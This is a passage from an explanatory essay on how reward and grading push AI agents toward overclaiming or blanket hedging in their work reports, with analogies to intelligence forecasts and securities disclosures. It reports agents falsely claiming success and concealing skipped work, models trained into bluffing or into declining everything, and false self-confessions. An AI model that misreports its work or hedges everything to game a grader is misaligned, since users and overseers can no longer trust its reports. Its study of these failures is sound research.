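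*MCAIR* (2026), which covers methods for monitoring and correcting unfaithful agents, uses a rubric that counts an answer as honest if it explicitly reports a problem. The check using this rubric leaves out successful runs, so an agent that reported a problem every time would pass. In *K-Bench* (2026), judges tagged the faults in 1,602 runs by agents working on scientific requests. Overclaiming was the most common tag, appearing in 31.4% of assessments. The other two honesty tags cover fabricated results and fabricated citations, so no honesty tag covers excessive doubt.

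*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) comes closer, with tests that compare how chat models hedge on controversial and settled topics and would expose a model that hedged equally on both. But the tests rely on a script that counts hedging words, and one of its measures records only whether an answer contains any. A count can't show whether a hedge applies to the doubtful claim. The tests also use general questions on subjects such as nutrition and history, so there is no record of the model's own work to compare with its answers.

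Advani's published counts allow a rough check of whether agents report failure on whole tasks they completed. The two AppWorld designs that sometimes admitted failure wrote "fail" in 454 runs. Advani also counts 454 failed runs in which the agent wrote "fail", so every run marked as a failure really was one. By the same arithmetic, the agents marked all 589 tasks they completed as successes. Their only errors were writing "success" in failed runs, which they did in three-quarters of them. Advani doesn't draw these conclusions, and the two sets of counts differ by two runs for each design, although the totals match. The agents also used old models such as GPT-4o, and one status per task can't show how an agent would hedge individual claims.

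Research on chat models suggests a similar imbalance. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty and so use little hedging language. It also cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% however good or bad their explanations were, which makes the figure as uninformative as the labels in report A.

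Models sometimes understate what they know. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Asked whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots, the agent multiplied the 1.1 million ballots cast in the primary by a historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. But it called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the probability at 25%. Turnout was over 2 million. On another question, the agent identified how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution and cited a precedent, but gave it an 8% chance. The Council adopted one in that way.

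Some caution was justified in the turnout forecast, because the estimate of 1.34 million was only 3% above the threshold. The unstable ratio was a good reason to stay close to 50%, but not to go down to 25%. Another of Schwarz's four examples looks more like overconfidence, because the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall as far as the question required, and it fell less. The examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see some events happen after giving them a low probability, so failures selected like this can't show how common underconfidence is. Schwarz calls the examples rare but gives no rate.

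Models can also confess to faults they don't have. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about hidden traits, such as fabricating citations on purpose. Llama 3.3 70B had no training in any of the four traits, but it falsely confessed to each on 17.5–20.0% of the 40 questions about it. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. On a set of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming on tests, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed three times and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B six times, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models never did.

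In a further set of 22 questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". The facts were the same both times, so its answer depended on the wording. Cooney and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model is poor at introspection. An agent writing a work report can check its log, so the false-confession rates probably overstate how often it would wrongly doubt its own actions.

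## Why punishing one failure can produce the other

Developers train agents by rewarding some outputs over others, and they choose between models partly by comparing scores. An agent's reports therefore tend toward whatever scores well. If only overclaims lose points, the agent can score well by hedging everything, and if only apparent success earns points, it can do so by overclaiming.

### The threshold for writing "verified"

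Suppose a grader compares each claim in a report with the record. The agent marks each claim "verified" or "unverified", and p is the probability that the record supports the claim. "Verified" earns 1 point if the claim is supported and loses k points if it isn't. "Unverified" earns u points either way. On average, "verified" then earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k.

This is more than u when

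p > (k + u) / (1 + k).

| Penalty for an overclaim (k) | Points for "unverified" (u) | Write "verified" when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (never) |

If a wrong "verified" carries no penalty and "unverified" earns no points, the agent should mark everything as verified, as in report A of the invoicing example. If "unverified" earns a full point, the agent can never gain by writing "verified", so it may as well write report B.

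When u is 0, the threshold is k/(1 + k). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) call this Chow's rule in *Honesty Is a Race*, a study of how rewards train models to bluff. C. K. Chow published it in 1970 for recognition systems that can classify an input or reject it.

A grader can derive k from how much of the user's time mistakes waste. In the invoicing example, rechecking a claim took 10 minutes and a missed fault wasted L minutes. If every unsupported claim is false, the user should accept a claim without rechecking it when (1 − p)L is less than 10. This requires p above 0.75 when L = 40, which matches k = 3, and p above 0.9 when L = 100, which matches k = 9.

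### When hedging costs nothing

Now suppose the grader checks only for overclaims, deducting k points for each one and giving nothing for true claims. Marking a claim "verified" then earns −(1 − p)k on average, and marking it "unverified" earns 0. "Unverified" is never worse, and is better whenever the agent has any doubt, so marking every claim as unverified is an optimal strategy.

With k = 3, report A scores −12 for its four overclaims and report D scores −3 for its one. Report B, which hedges everything, and report C, which is faithful, both score 0, so an agent that is slightly unsure of its evidence does better by writing B.

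The remedy is to charge for underclaims too. If each one costs m points, "unverified" loses pm on average and "verified" loses (1 − p)k, so the agent should write "verified" when

p > k / (k + m).

With k = 3 and m = 1, the threshold is 0.75 again. Report C still scores 0, but B now scores −6, slightly worse than D's −5. As m shrinks toward 0, the threshold rises toward 1.

A developer who raises the reward for "unverified" also lowers the penalty for underclaiming, whether or not they intend to. An agent that hedges a supported claim earns u instead of 1, so it loses 1 − u. An agent that overclaims loses k and also misses the u points it could have earned by answering "unverified", so its total loss is k + u. Substituting k + u for k and 1 − u for m in k/(k + m) gives (k + u)/(1 + k), the first formula.

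When m is 0, an agent may hedge even a claim about its own actions and write "I believe I ran the tests". The agent can look up the action in its own log, so p is close to 1, which would otherwise be well above the threshold even when k is 9. But with m at 0, the threshold is 1. If p is 0.99, the agent loses 0.01k on average by stating the claim plainly and nothing by hedging it. If p is exactly 1, the two labels earn the same, so the scoring gives the agent no reason to prefer the plain statement.

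Giving credit for hedges also reduces the agent's incentive to check its work. Suppose the invoicing agent thinks there is a 60% chance that exported PDFs show the right date, and it could find out by exporting one. With k = 3 and u = 0, hedging scores 0. Exporting first scores 0.6 on average, because the agent can write "verified" if the date is right and "unverified" if it isn't. With u = 0.5, hedging scores 0.5 and exporting first averages 0.8, so checking adds only 0.3 instead of 0.6. If the grader penalizes only overclaims, checking adds nothing, because a hedge scores as much as a correct "verified".

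### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the grader is always right about the record. Real graders miss some overclaims, which pushes the agent toward overclaiming, and wrongly flag some supported claims, which pushes it toward hedging.

Suppose u is 0, and an overclaim that the grader misses earns the full point. If the grader catches a fraction d of overclaims, an agent that writes "verified" next to a claim it knows is unsupported earns 1 − d(1 + k) on average. With k = 3, that average is positive if the grader catches fewer than a quarter of overclaims. The agent then does best by marking everything as verified, despite the penalty.

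If the grader instead wrongly flags a fraction f of supported claims, an agent that is certain of a claim earns 1 − f(1 + k) on average by stating it. With k = 9, this is negative if the grader wrongly flags more than a tenth of supported claims, so the agent does best by hedging even what it knows. Raising k can make up for a grader that misses overclaims, but it also increases the loss from each false alarm, so a developer can't fix a poor grader by raising k alone.

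### Tests that reward guessing

Most AI benchmarks use the scoring in the first row of the table, with no penalty for errors and no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; first version September 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Under accuracy scoring, "I don't know" always earns zero, while any guess with some chance of being right earns more than zero on average, so a model gets the best expected score by never abstaining.

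Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even on WildBench an unhelpful "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with factual errors. SWE-bench, another of the ten, tests whether models can repair real software. It gives an incorrect repair and an admission of uncertainty the same score, so tuning an agent to do well on it does not reward the agent for admitting that a repair might not work.

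Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

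Kalai and colleagues propose that graders state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Graders might write that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The right threshold varies with the setting, and a model cannot adjust to an unstated penalty. Under instructions that gave credit only for correct answers, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

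They then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table gives the average score without this check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Penalty of 1, rubric not stated | Penalty of 1, rubric stated |
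|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that cut errors. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

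When the rubric told models to guess, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. They also report that this improved accuracy by one or two points, but because the prompt only chooses between answers, the result is little evidence about abstaining.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the instructions stated the penalty. Declining every question would have scored 0. The models were too confident to benefit from being told the penalty. This creates a danger in training that the threshold formula alone does not show, because an overconfident model can raise its score either by learning which of its answers are weak or by declining everything, and declining everything is easier to learn.

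The experiment did not train any model, and its factual questions mostly tested what a model remembers, whereas an agent writing a work report can consult its log. Each response was also either an answer or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out phrases such as "I would guess", the usual form of hedging in reports. Their criticism of benchmarks applies most directly to work reports, since developers use tests like SWE-bench to compare the coding agents that write them.

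### A model that stopped answering

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models under different payoffs to see what they learned. They used GRPO, a training method that has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that earn more than the group's average reward more likely.

In one set of runs, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer had a penalty subtracted. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so by Chow's rule answering should score higher on average than "I don't know" as long as the penalty is below 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at each of four penalties, two below this value and two above, and tested it on 500 new problems.

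| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Share of problems the model declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model answered almost no problems. It declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that applied the threshold to each problem separately would have kept answering those, since it was almost certain to get them right. This model instead learned to say "I don't know" regardless of the problem, which is the same failure as marking every claim in a report as unverified.

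These runs also show that a harsh penalty for errors is equivalent to a large reward for admitting ignorance. GRPO compares each answer's reward only with the group's average, so adding 9.38 to every reward doesn't affect training. With that addition, a correct answer gets 10.38, a wrong one gets 0, and "I don't know" gets a guaranteed 9.38. The model learned to answer "I don't know".

At a penalty of 2.93, just above the predicted limit, the model did better than expected. Its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past the required 75% within 40 steps, so answering began to earn a net reward before the model had stopped answering. The model also became somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in five or fewer of eight attempts before training and 1% of the others. A moderate penalty can therefore teach a model to hedge where it is weak, but this is a single run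 with one very small model.

Other training studies have found both failures, according to Bottman and Oblomkov's review. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a model temporarily abstained too much under one penalty and abstained on everything under a harsher one. Song and colleagues (2025) found that training for correct answers made models less likely to refuse math problems that have no solution. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding models for refusing only those restored the refusals.

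### Bluffing about code

Another experiment is closer to a verification report. The model reads a Python function and labels it "correct" or "buggy". With a "buggy" label, it must give a counterexample, which is an input that makes the function fail. A program can check the counterexample by running the function on it. There is no comparable way to confirm a "correct" label, because passing tests does not prove that a function is right.

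The reward pays an amount b for "correct" without checking it, and an amount r for "buggy" if the counterexample works. An answer of "buggy" with a failed counterexample earns nothing. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a counterexample earns r with probability p, where p is now the model's success rate at finding one, so it earns pr on average. Honest attempts should survive training if pr is greater than b, or

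pr/b > 1.

This is the same comparison as before, but the guaranteed reward now goes to the overclaim. In the math runs, too high a reward for "I don't know" made the model hedge, whereas here too high a reward for "correct" makes it report everything as correct.

A small difference in payoff is enough to make a model bluff more. One of the models, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before training. With b = 0.3 and r = 0.388, an attempt earned 0.285 on average, 0.015 less than a bluff. If two of eight answers to the same question are bluffs, the bluffs score about 0.011 above the group's average and the attempts about 0.004 below it. This gap made bluffs more common with each step, and after 20 steps the model called every buggy function correct.

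Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the rule on logic puzzles, in which a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with the model giving the honest answer in 20% of cases or fewer. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, and neither did a few runs slightly below 1. The rule applies to the version of GRPO they used. The standard version also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which moves the threshold.

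### Paying too much for "buggy"

By this rule, raising r should only ever help. But training on one function also changes the model's answers about others. When the model learns to call correct functions "correct", it becomes more likely to say the same about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition. A training step makes the model more likely to call buggy functions buggy when

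p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s(W_o c)/(W_t b).

Here p̃ is the average success rate on buggy functions, with the most weight on those where the model still gives both answers. W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model still is about buggy and correct functions, respectively. The penalty for calling a correct function buggy is c, and s measures how strongly an update on correct functions carries over to buggy ones. As the model settles on an answer for the correct functions, W_o shrinks and the pull weakens. On code, κ starts at roughly 1, so runs with pr/b between 1 and about 2 first move toward bluffing and later recover.

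The carry-over also works in the other direction, since rewarding "buggy" on buggy functions makes the model more likely to say it about correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements before training that this effect would outweigh what the model learned from the correct functions once pr/b passed about 2.2. They ran both code models, the second of which was Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), at several ratios.

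| pr/b | Qwen coder: buggy functions caught | Qwen coder: correct functions called correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy functions caught | Phi-3.5-mini: correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught far more bugs than before, but they also called about half of the correct functions buggy. They did this even though "buggy" earned nothing on a correct function, where no counterexample could work, while "correct" earned 0.3. A developer who worked out the best answer for each function separately would have expected the larger reward to do no harm.

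With buggy and correct functions weighted equally, the Qwen coder was right 73% of the time before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Changing the reward mostly traded one kind of error for the other. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same model on buggy functions alone, it caught all of them within 20 steps, but by step 30 it no longer judged any correct function to be correct. An agent trained only on cases where doubt is right could similarly learn to doubt everything. The comparison with reports is only an analogy, though, because calling a correct function buggy is a false accusation rather than a hedge.

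Models sometimes retained the distinction internally after they stopped reporting it. On one version of the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training. The classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle well after training runs that left the model giving the same answer to almost every puzzle, so at least in this case, missing information did not explain the blanket answer.

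### Generous, then cut

Below the threshold, bluffs replace honest attempts, but the model also gets better at the task with practice. If its success rate rises far enough while it is still trying, honest attempts start to earn more reward than bluffs and become more common again. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the model's improvement and the spread of bluffing.

To show that the improvement mattered, they compared the normal reward with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random. The lottery gave the reward as often as the model succeeded before training, so the two rewards were worth the same at the start, but under the lottery the model gained nothing by improving. On the logic puzzles, at a pr/b of 0.95, all four runs with the normal reward recovered and gave the honest answer in 68–85% of cases by the end, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

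This suggests a schedule for developers who want to end training at a low reward:

1. Train at a generous reward, with pr/b above 1 and the checks switched on, so that the model's success rate rises.
2. Measure the success rate again, and cut the reward once the new rate keeps the ratio above 1.

In one test on puzzles with three-step proofs, the first phase raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. After the reward cut, the model gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time in three runs and finished at 78–82%. When the same starting model trained at the lower reward throughout, that rate fell to 4–15% before finishing at 20–47%. The first phase of this test was stricter about evidence than "generous" suggests, since it rewarded only answers with valid proof and gave no reward for bluffs. On easier puzzles, where Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule in only one run, it mainly avoided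 a temporary dip.

For work reports, the equivalent would be to give a large reward at first for claims that the agent has backed with a check, and to reduce it once the agent checks reliably. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this. Their models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, were trained for at most 200 steps, and gave a single answer per question. Each result on code comes from one run. The study is good evidence that rewards can push a model into either failure, but the reward ratios at which this happened are unlikely to hold for large agents.

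### Pressure toward claiming success

Human raters can push models toward overclaiming. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets of human preferences used to train chat models and found that the raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In the threshold formula, this bias makes u negative. If k is 1 and raters take off half a point for a hedge, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so a model scores better by stating some claims that are probably wrong. The finding concerns the chat models of that time, and today's raters may have different instructions.

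In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes a related pressure on agents that he calls apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He draws mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and writes that he "virtually never" sees an agent say it is unsure whether it did a good job.

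In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it failed. In another, the user asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new ones. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the user asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

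Greenblatt suspects that the cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade. If graders can't easily see that a part is missing, an agent gets a higher reward by skipping the difficult parts and not mentioning them than by attempting them and visibly failing. This is the case in the calculation above where the grader catches too few overclaims. He presents this explanation as a guess, and he lacks access to the training data needed to test it.

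Some evidence about graders fits his explanation. Advani's judges preferred false claims of success to admissions of failure, so a developer who trained agents with similar judges would reward overclaiming. Greenblatt finds that AI reviewers sometimes accept an agent's misleading account of its work, and that runs which cheat and overstate their results can look better to reviewers while achieving less.

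His attempts to stop the behavior show how a rule meant to prevent overclaims can encourage them. He gave the agent a checklist and did not let it finish until it had printed a sentence saying it had completed the task thoroughly. This improved the work, but the agent sometimes printed the sentence when it wasn't true, which let it stop when an honest report would have required it to keep working.

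Greenblatt's examples come from real work reports, but he uses agents on unusually hard tasks with little supervision, and he expects these problems to be less common in ordinary programming. He also gave a 70% chance that they would be much reduced within a year on comparable tasks. His account shows how agents overclaim in practice and suggests a plausible cause, but it can't establish how much of the behavior comes from grading.

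The evidence for the opposite pressure, from punishment toward hedging, comes from single answers to quiz questions, math problems and puzzles. A work report contains many claims, which could make the pressure stronger. Suppose a grader gives a whole report 1 point if everything marked "verified" is supported, and takes off 3 points if anything isn't. An agent has ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being supported, well above the 75% threshold. The chance that all ten are supported is only 60%, so marking all ten as verified loses 0.6 points on average. Marking one as verified and hedging the other nine earns 0.8 on average. A grader who scores each claim separately does not create this incentive.

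## The same trade-off in intelligence estimates and company disclosures

Intelligence analysts and company executives both have reason to qualify what they write about the future, because a confident statement that turns out wrong can bring an inquiry or a lawsuit. This holds even when the qualifications make the statement less useful.

### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the September 11 attacks, and later for reading too much into the evidence when they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has missed a threat starts issuing warnings on weaker evidence. The resulting false alarms damage its credibility, so it demands stronger evidence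 again and becomes more likely to miss the next threat.

None of this makes analysts better at telling real threats from false ones. Suppose analysts rate the evidence of instability in 200 governments, half of which are unstable. The ratings within each half follow a bell curve, and the unstable governments score one standard deviation higher on average. Better evidence would widen that gap to two standard deviations.

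| Analyst | Unstable governments flagged (of 100) | Stable governments flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 84 | 50 |
| Warns reluctantly | 50 | 16 |
| Has better evidence | 84 | 16 |

Blame can move an analyst between the first and second rows, but reaching the third takes better evidence or better analysis. Similarly, penalizing overclaims can make an agent write "unverified" more often without making it better at recognizing which of its claims are weak.

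Analysts who expect blame for either error can also write estimates that no outcome could contradict. Tetlock and Mellers give a made-up example in which an agency says North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats, but a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp turn toward either confrontation or conciliation. The agency could claim to have been right whether North Korea attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or did nothing new. Tetlock and Mellers argue that such vagueness is a rational response to unpredictable blame. They base this argument on incentives and psychological research, and did not measure whether estimates became vaguer after each scandal.

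They propose having analysts assign numerical probabilities to clearly defined events and scoring the analysts over many forecasts, because a single forecast is weak evidence of accuracy. If events that analysts rate at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the analysts are overconfident. The basic score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so an analyst gains nothing by adjusting a forecast to suit the latest critic.

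Policymakers who consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm could give it more weight, but they would have to do so openly instead of pressing analysts for higher probabilities. Similarly, in the invoicing example, the agent would report how well the record supports each claim, and the user would decide which claims are worth a ten-minute recheck.

Tetlock and Mellers concede that the first agency to try this would take a risk, because it would expose its own mistakes and might do worse than prediction markets. MITRE, a US research organization, records another objection from analysts, who say that if they wait until they are confident, policymakers will have no time to prepare. That is a good reason not to demand certainty, but agencies can still score early warnings if analysts attach a probability to them, such as 20%. A decade later, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reported in *Tracking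 accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations still did not track their accuracy.

### Canadian analysts who gave numbers

One Canadian government unit did attach numbers to its forecasts, though only in internal versions of its reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts chose from nine probabilities between 0 and 100%, and experts from outside the unit determined what had happened.

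The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. The analysts scored 0.94 for separating events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They were also underconfident, because events they called likely happened more often than they expected and events they called unlikely happened less often.

The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, so Mandel and Barnes suspect that a professional norm of caution is the cause. But the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, where someone who only wanted to play it safe would have put most of them, so they were not hedging everything.

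Because the analysts were consistently too timid, Mandel and Barnes could correct their forecasts afterwards with a formula that moves probabilities away from 50%:

t = f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2),

where f is the original forecast and t the corrected one. A forecast of 75%, for example, becomes about 92%. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. When Mandel and Barnes rounded the results to the nine values the analysts already used, the gap was still only 4.6 points.

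Mandel and Barnes chose the correction's exponent, 2.2, because it best fitted these same forecasts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. They warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Rounding also turned every 90% into 100%, which allows no chance of being wrong. And readers who already adjust for an agency's timidity would adjust twice unless they knew about the change.

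A correction like this could not repair blanket hedging. The formula leaves 50% at 50%, and if an analyst gave every event a 60% chance, it would raise them all to 71%. The Canadian forecasts could be corrected because the analysts had already separated likely events from unlikely ones. No formula could separate the claims in report B, because they all have the same label.

The study may also have missed some of the most heavily hedged forecasts. The unit assigned no number to 16% of its unconditional forecasts because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague. When Mandel and Barnes treated these as 50% forecasts, the average squared error rose from 0.074 to 0.097, still far better than the 0.25 an analyst would get by always answering 50%.

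In a reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suggest that the questions may have been easy. Almost all of the forecasts (96%) covered less than a year, and the experts judged difficulty after the fact, when an outcome can look more predictable than it was. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. Among the 2,013 that could be scored, it again found good accuracy and underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that the accuracy came mainly from easy topics.

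Other national security officials are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed nearly 1,900 of them from NATO allies and partner countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. They were answering quick survey questions, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts and have them reviewed by managers. This fits Mandel and Barnes's suggestion that accountability made the analysts cautious, but the two groups also answered different questions, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

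### When a company's warning counts

If a US company publishes a forecast that proves too optimistic, shareholders may sue it for misleading them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" against such suits. A company is not liable for a forward-looking statement, such as a sales projection, if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the results differ. The company is also protected if the statement was immaterial or if the shareholders can't prove that whoever made or approved it knew it was false. Some statements get no protection, including those a company makes when it first sells shares to the public.

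Congress wanted companies to publish more forecasts. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) observed that companies did not at first use the safe harbor to publish more or better forecasts. One explanation was that courts had given little guidance on how the safe harbor applied.

The law's wording makes the definition of a meaningful warning important. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes a congressional report that tells courts to examine only the warning, not the speaker's state of mind. On that reading, a good enough warning protects even a forecast that the speaker did not believe. If "all forecasts are uncertain" were good enough, a company could give investors forecasts it did not believe and protect itself by adding that sentence. A grader that excused overclaims whenever a report carried a general disclaimer would give agents the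 same loophole.

In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, tried to draw the line. Baxter, a medical products company, repeatedly forecast strong growth for 2002. That July it published disappointing results, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Shareholders alleged that Baxter had kept quiet about several problems. They said it had closed plants that were its main source of low-cost dialysis products, and that a sterility failure had forced it to destroy batches of another major product, at a loss of more than $10 million.

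Baxter pointed to its published warning, which listed interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity, product testing and many other risks, including legal developments concerning particular dialysis products. A lower court accepted this defense and dismissed the suit. The Seventh Circuit agreed that the warning was not boilerplate, because it included information specific to Baxter, but held that this was not enough by itself. Otherwise any company could list its lines of business, say that problems might arise in any of them, and escape liability "even if a precipice was in sight."

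The court said a warning is specific enough if it identifies the principal risks at the time of the forecast, even if something else later causes the trouble. The shareholders did not yet have access to Baxter's internal documents, and the judges saw no reason to assume at that stage that its list of risks met this standard. They also noted that Baxter had left its forecasts and its warning unchanged after the plant closures and the sterility failure. They therefore let the suit continue, without deciding whether the warning was adequate.

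A company that knows of a particular danger can't rely on a vaguer warning either. Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, describes a 2010 appeals court decision that faulted American Express for not warning investors about a specific risk. The company knew that rising defaults on certain bonds threatened investments held by one of its businesses.

A review by the law firm Paul, Weiss found that many courts still dismissed suits after *Asher* before shareholders could obtain internal documents, because they judged the company's warnings meaningful.

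### Why the lists of risks keep growing

Requiring specific warnings has not made company reports concise. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), legal teams advise companies to list generic hazards exhaustively, such as geopolitical tensions and natural disasters, to protect against shareholder suits. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary when the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* reports that many companies kept their long lists and added the summary, which made some reports longer.

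The safe harbor helps to explain this, because a company can lose its protection by leaving out an important risk, but the statute sets no penalty for adding fifty unimportant ones. This is the case from the previous section in which hedging carries no penalty. If a grader rewards specific caveats but never deducts points for useless ones, an agent might similarly list every browser, time zone and operating system it had not tested.

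In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins suggested that companies or the SEC could publish the risks common to most businesses separately, so that each annual report covers only the company's own. As an alternative, he suggested a new safe harbor that could reduce the pressure to list every conceivable event. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce favors a safe harbor for events that affect most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, an investor, replied that even when a risk is common, investors need to know how exposed each company is.

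That objection applies to agents too. A developer could move "AI can make mistakes" out of every report and into the product's documentation with little loss, but caveats about what the agent left untested in a particular job belong in the report on that job.

### What carries over to agents

The test in *Asher* applies well to an agent's caveats. In the OpenCode case, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked" identifies the main risk that remained when the agent wrote its report, while "Some of this may be wrong" identifies no specific risk. The caveat also has to change with the work. If the agent later starts OpenCode successfully but copies the old sentence into its next report, it underclaims. If OpenCode hangs and the agent still writes only that startup remains to be checked, it omits a failure the user needs to know about.

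The court also refused to find fraud merely because events had turned out badly. Graders should be equally careful with hindsight. If a program crashes an hour after the agent's report, whether the agent should have warned about it depends on what the agent had and had not checked when it wrote the report.

Companies have some reasons to be vague that agents usually lack. The Seventh Circuit accepted that Baxter need not publish all its assumptions, because rivals could exploit the details. An agent reporting to the person who assigned the task seldom has such a reason to withhold what it knows. Companies also hedge to limit liability, but agents don't face lawsuits and hedge because of what graders rewarded in training. A developer can change that scoring without waiting for Congress or the courts, but an agent that has learned to hedge may keep doing so with users who would prefer a plain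 answer.

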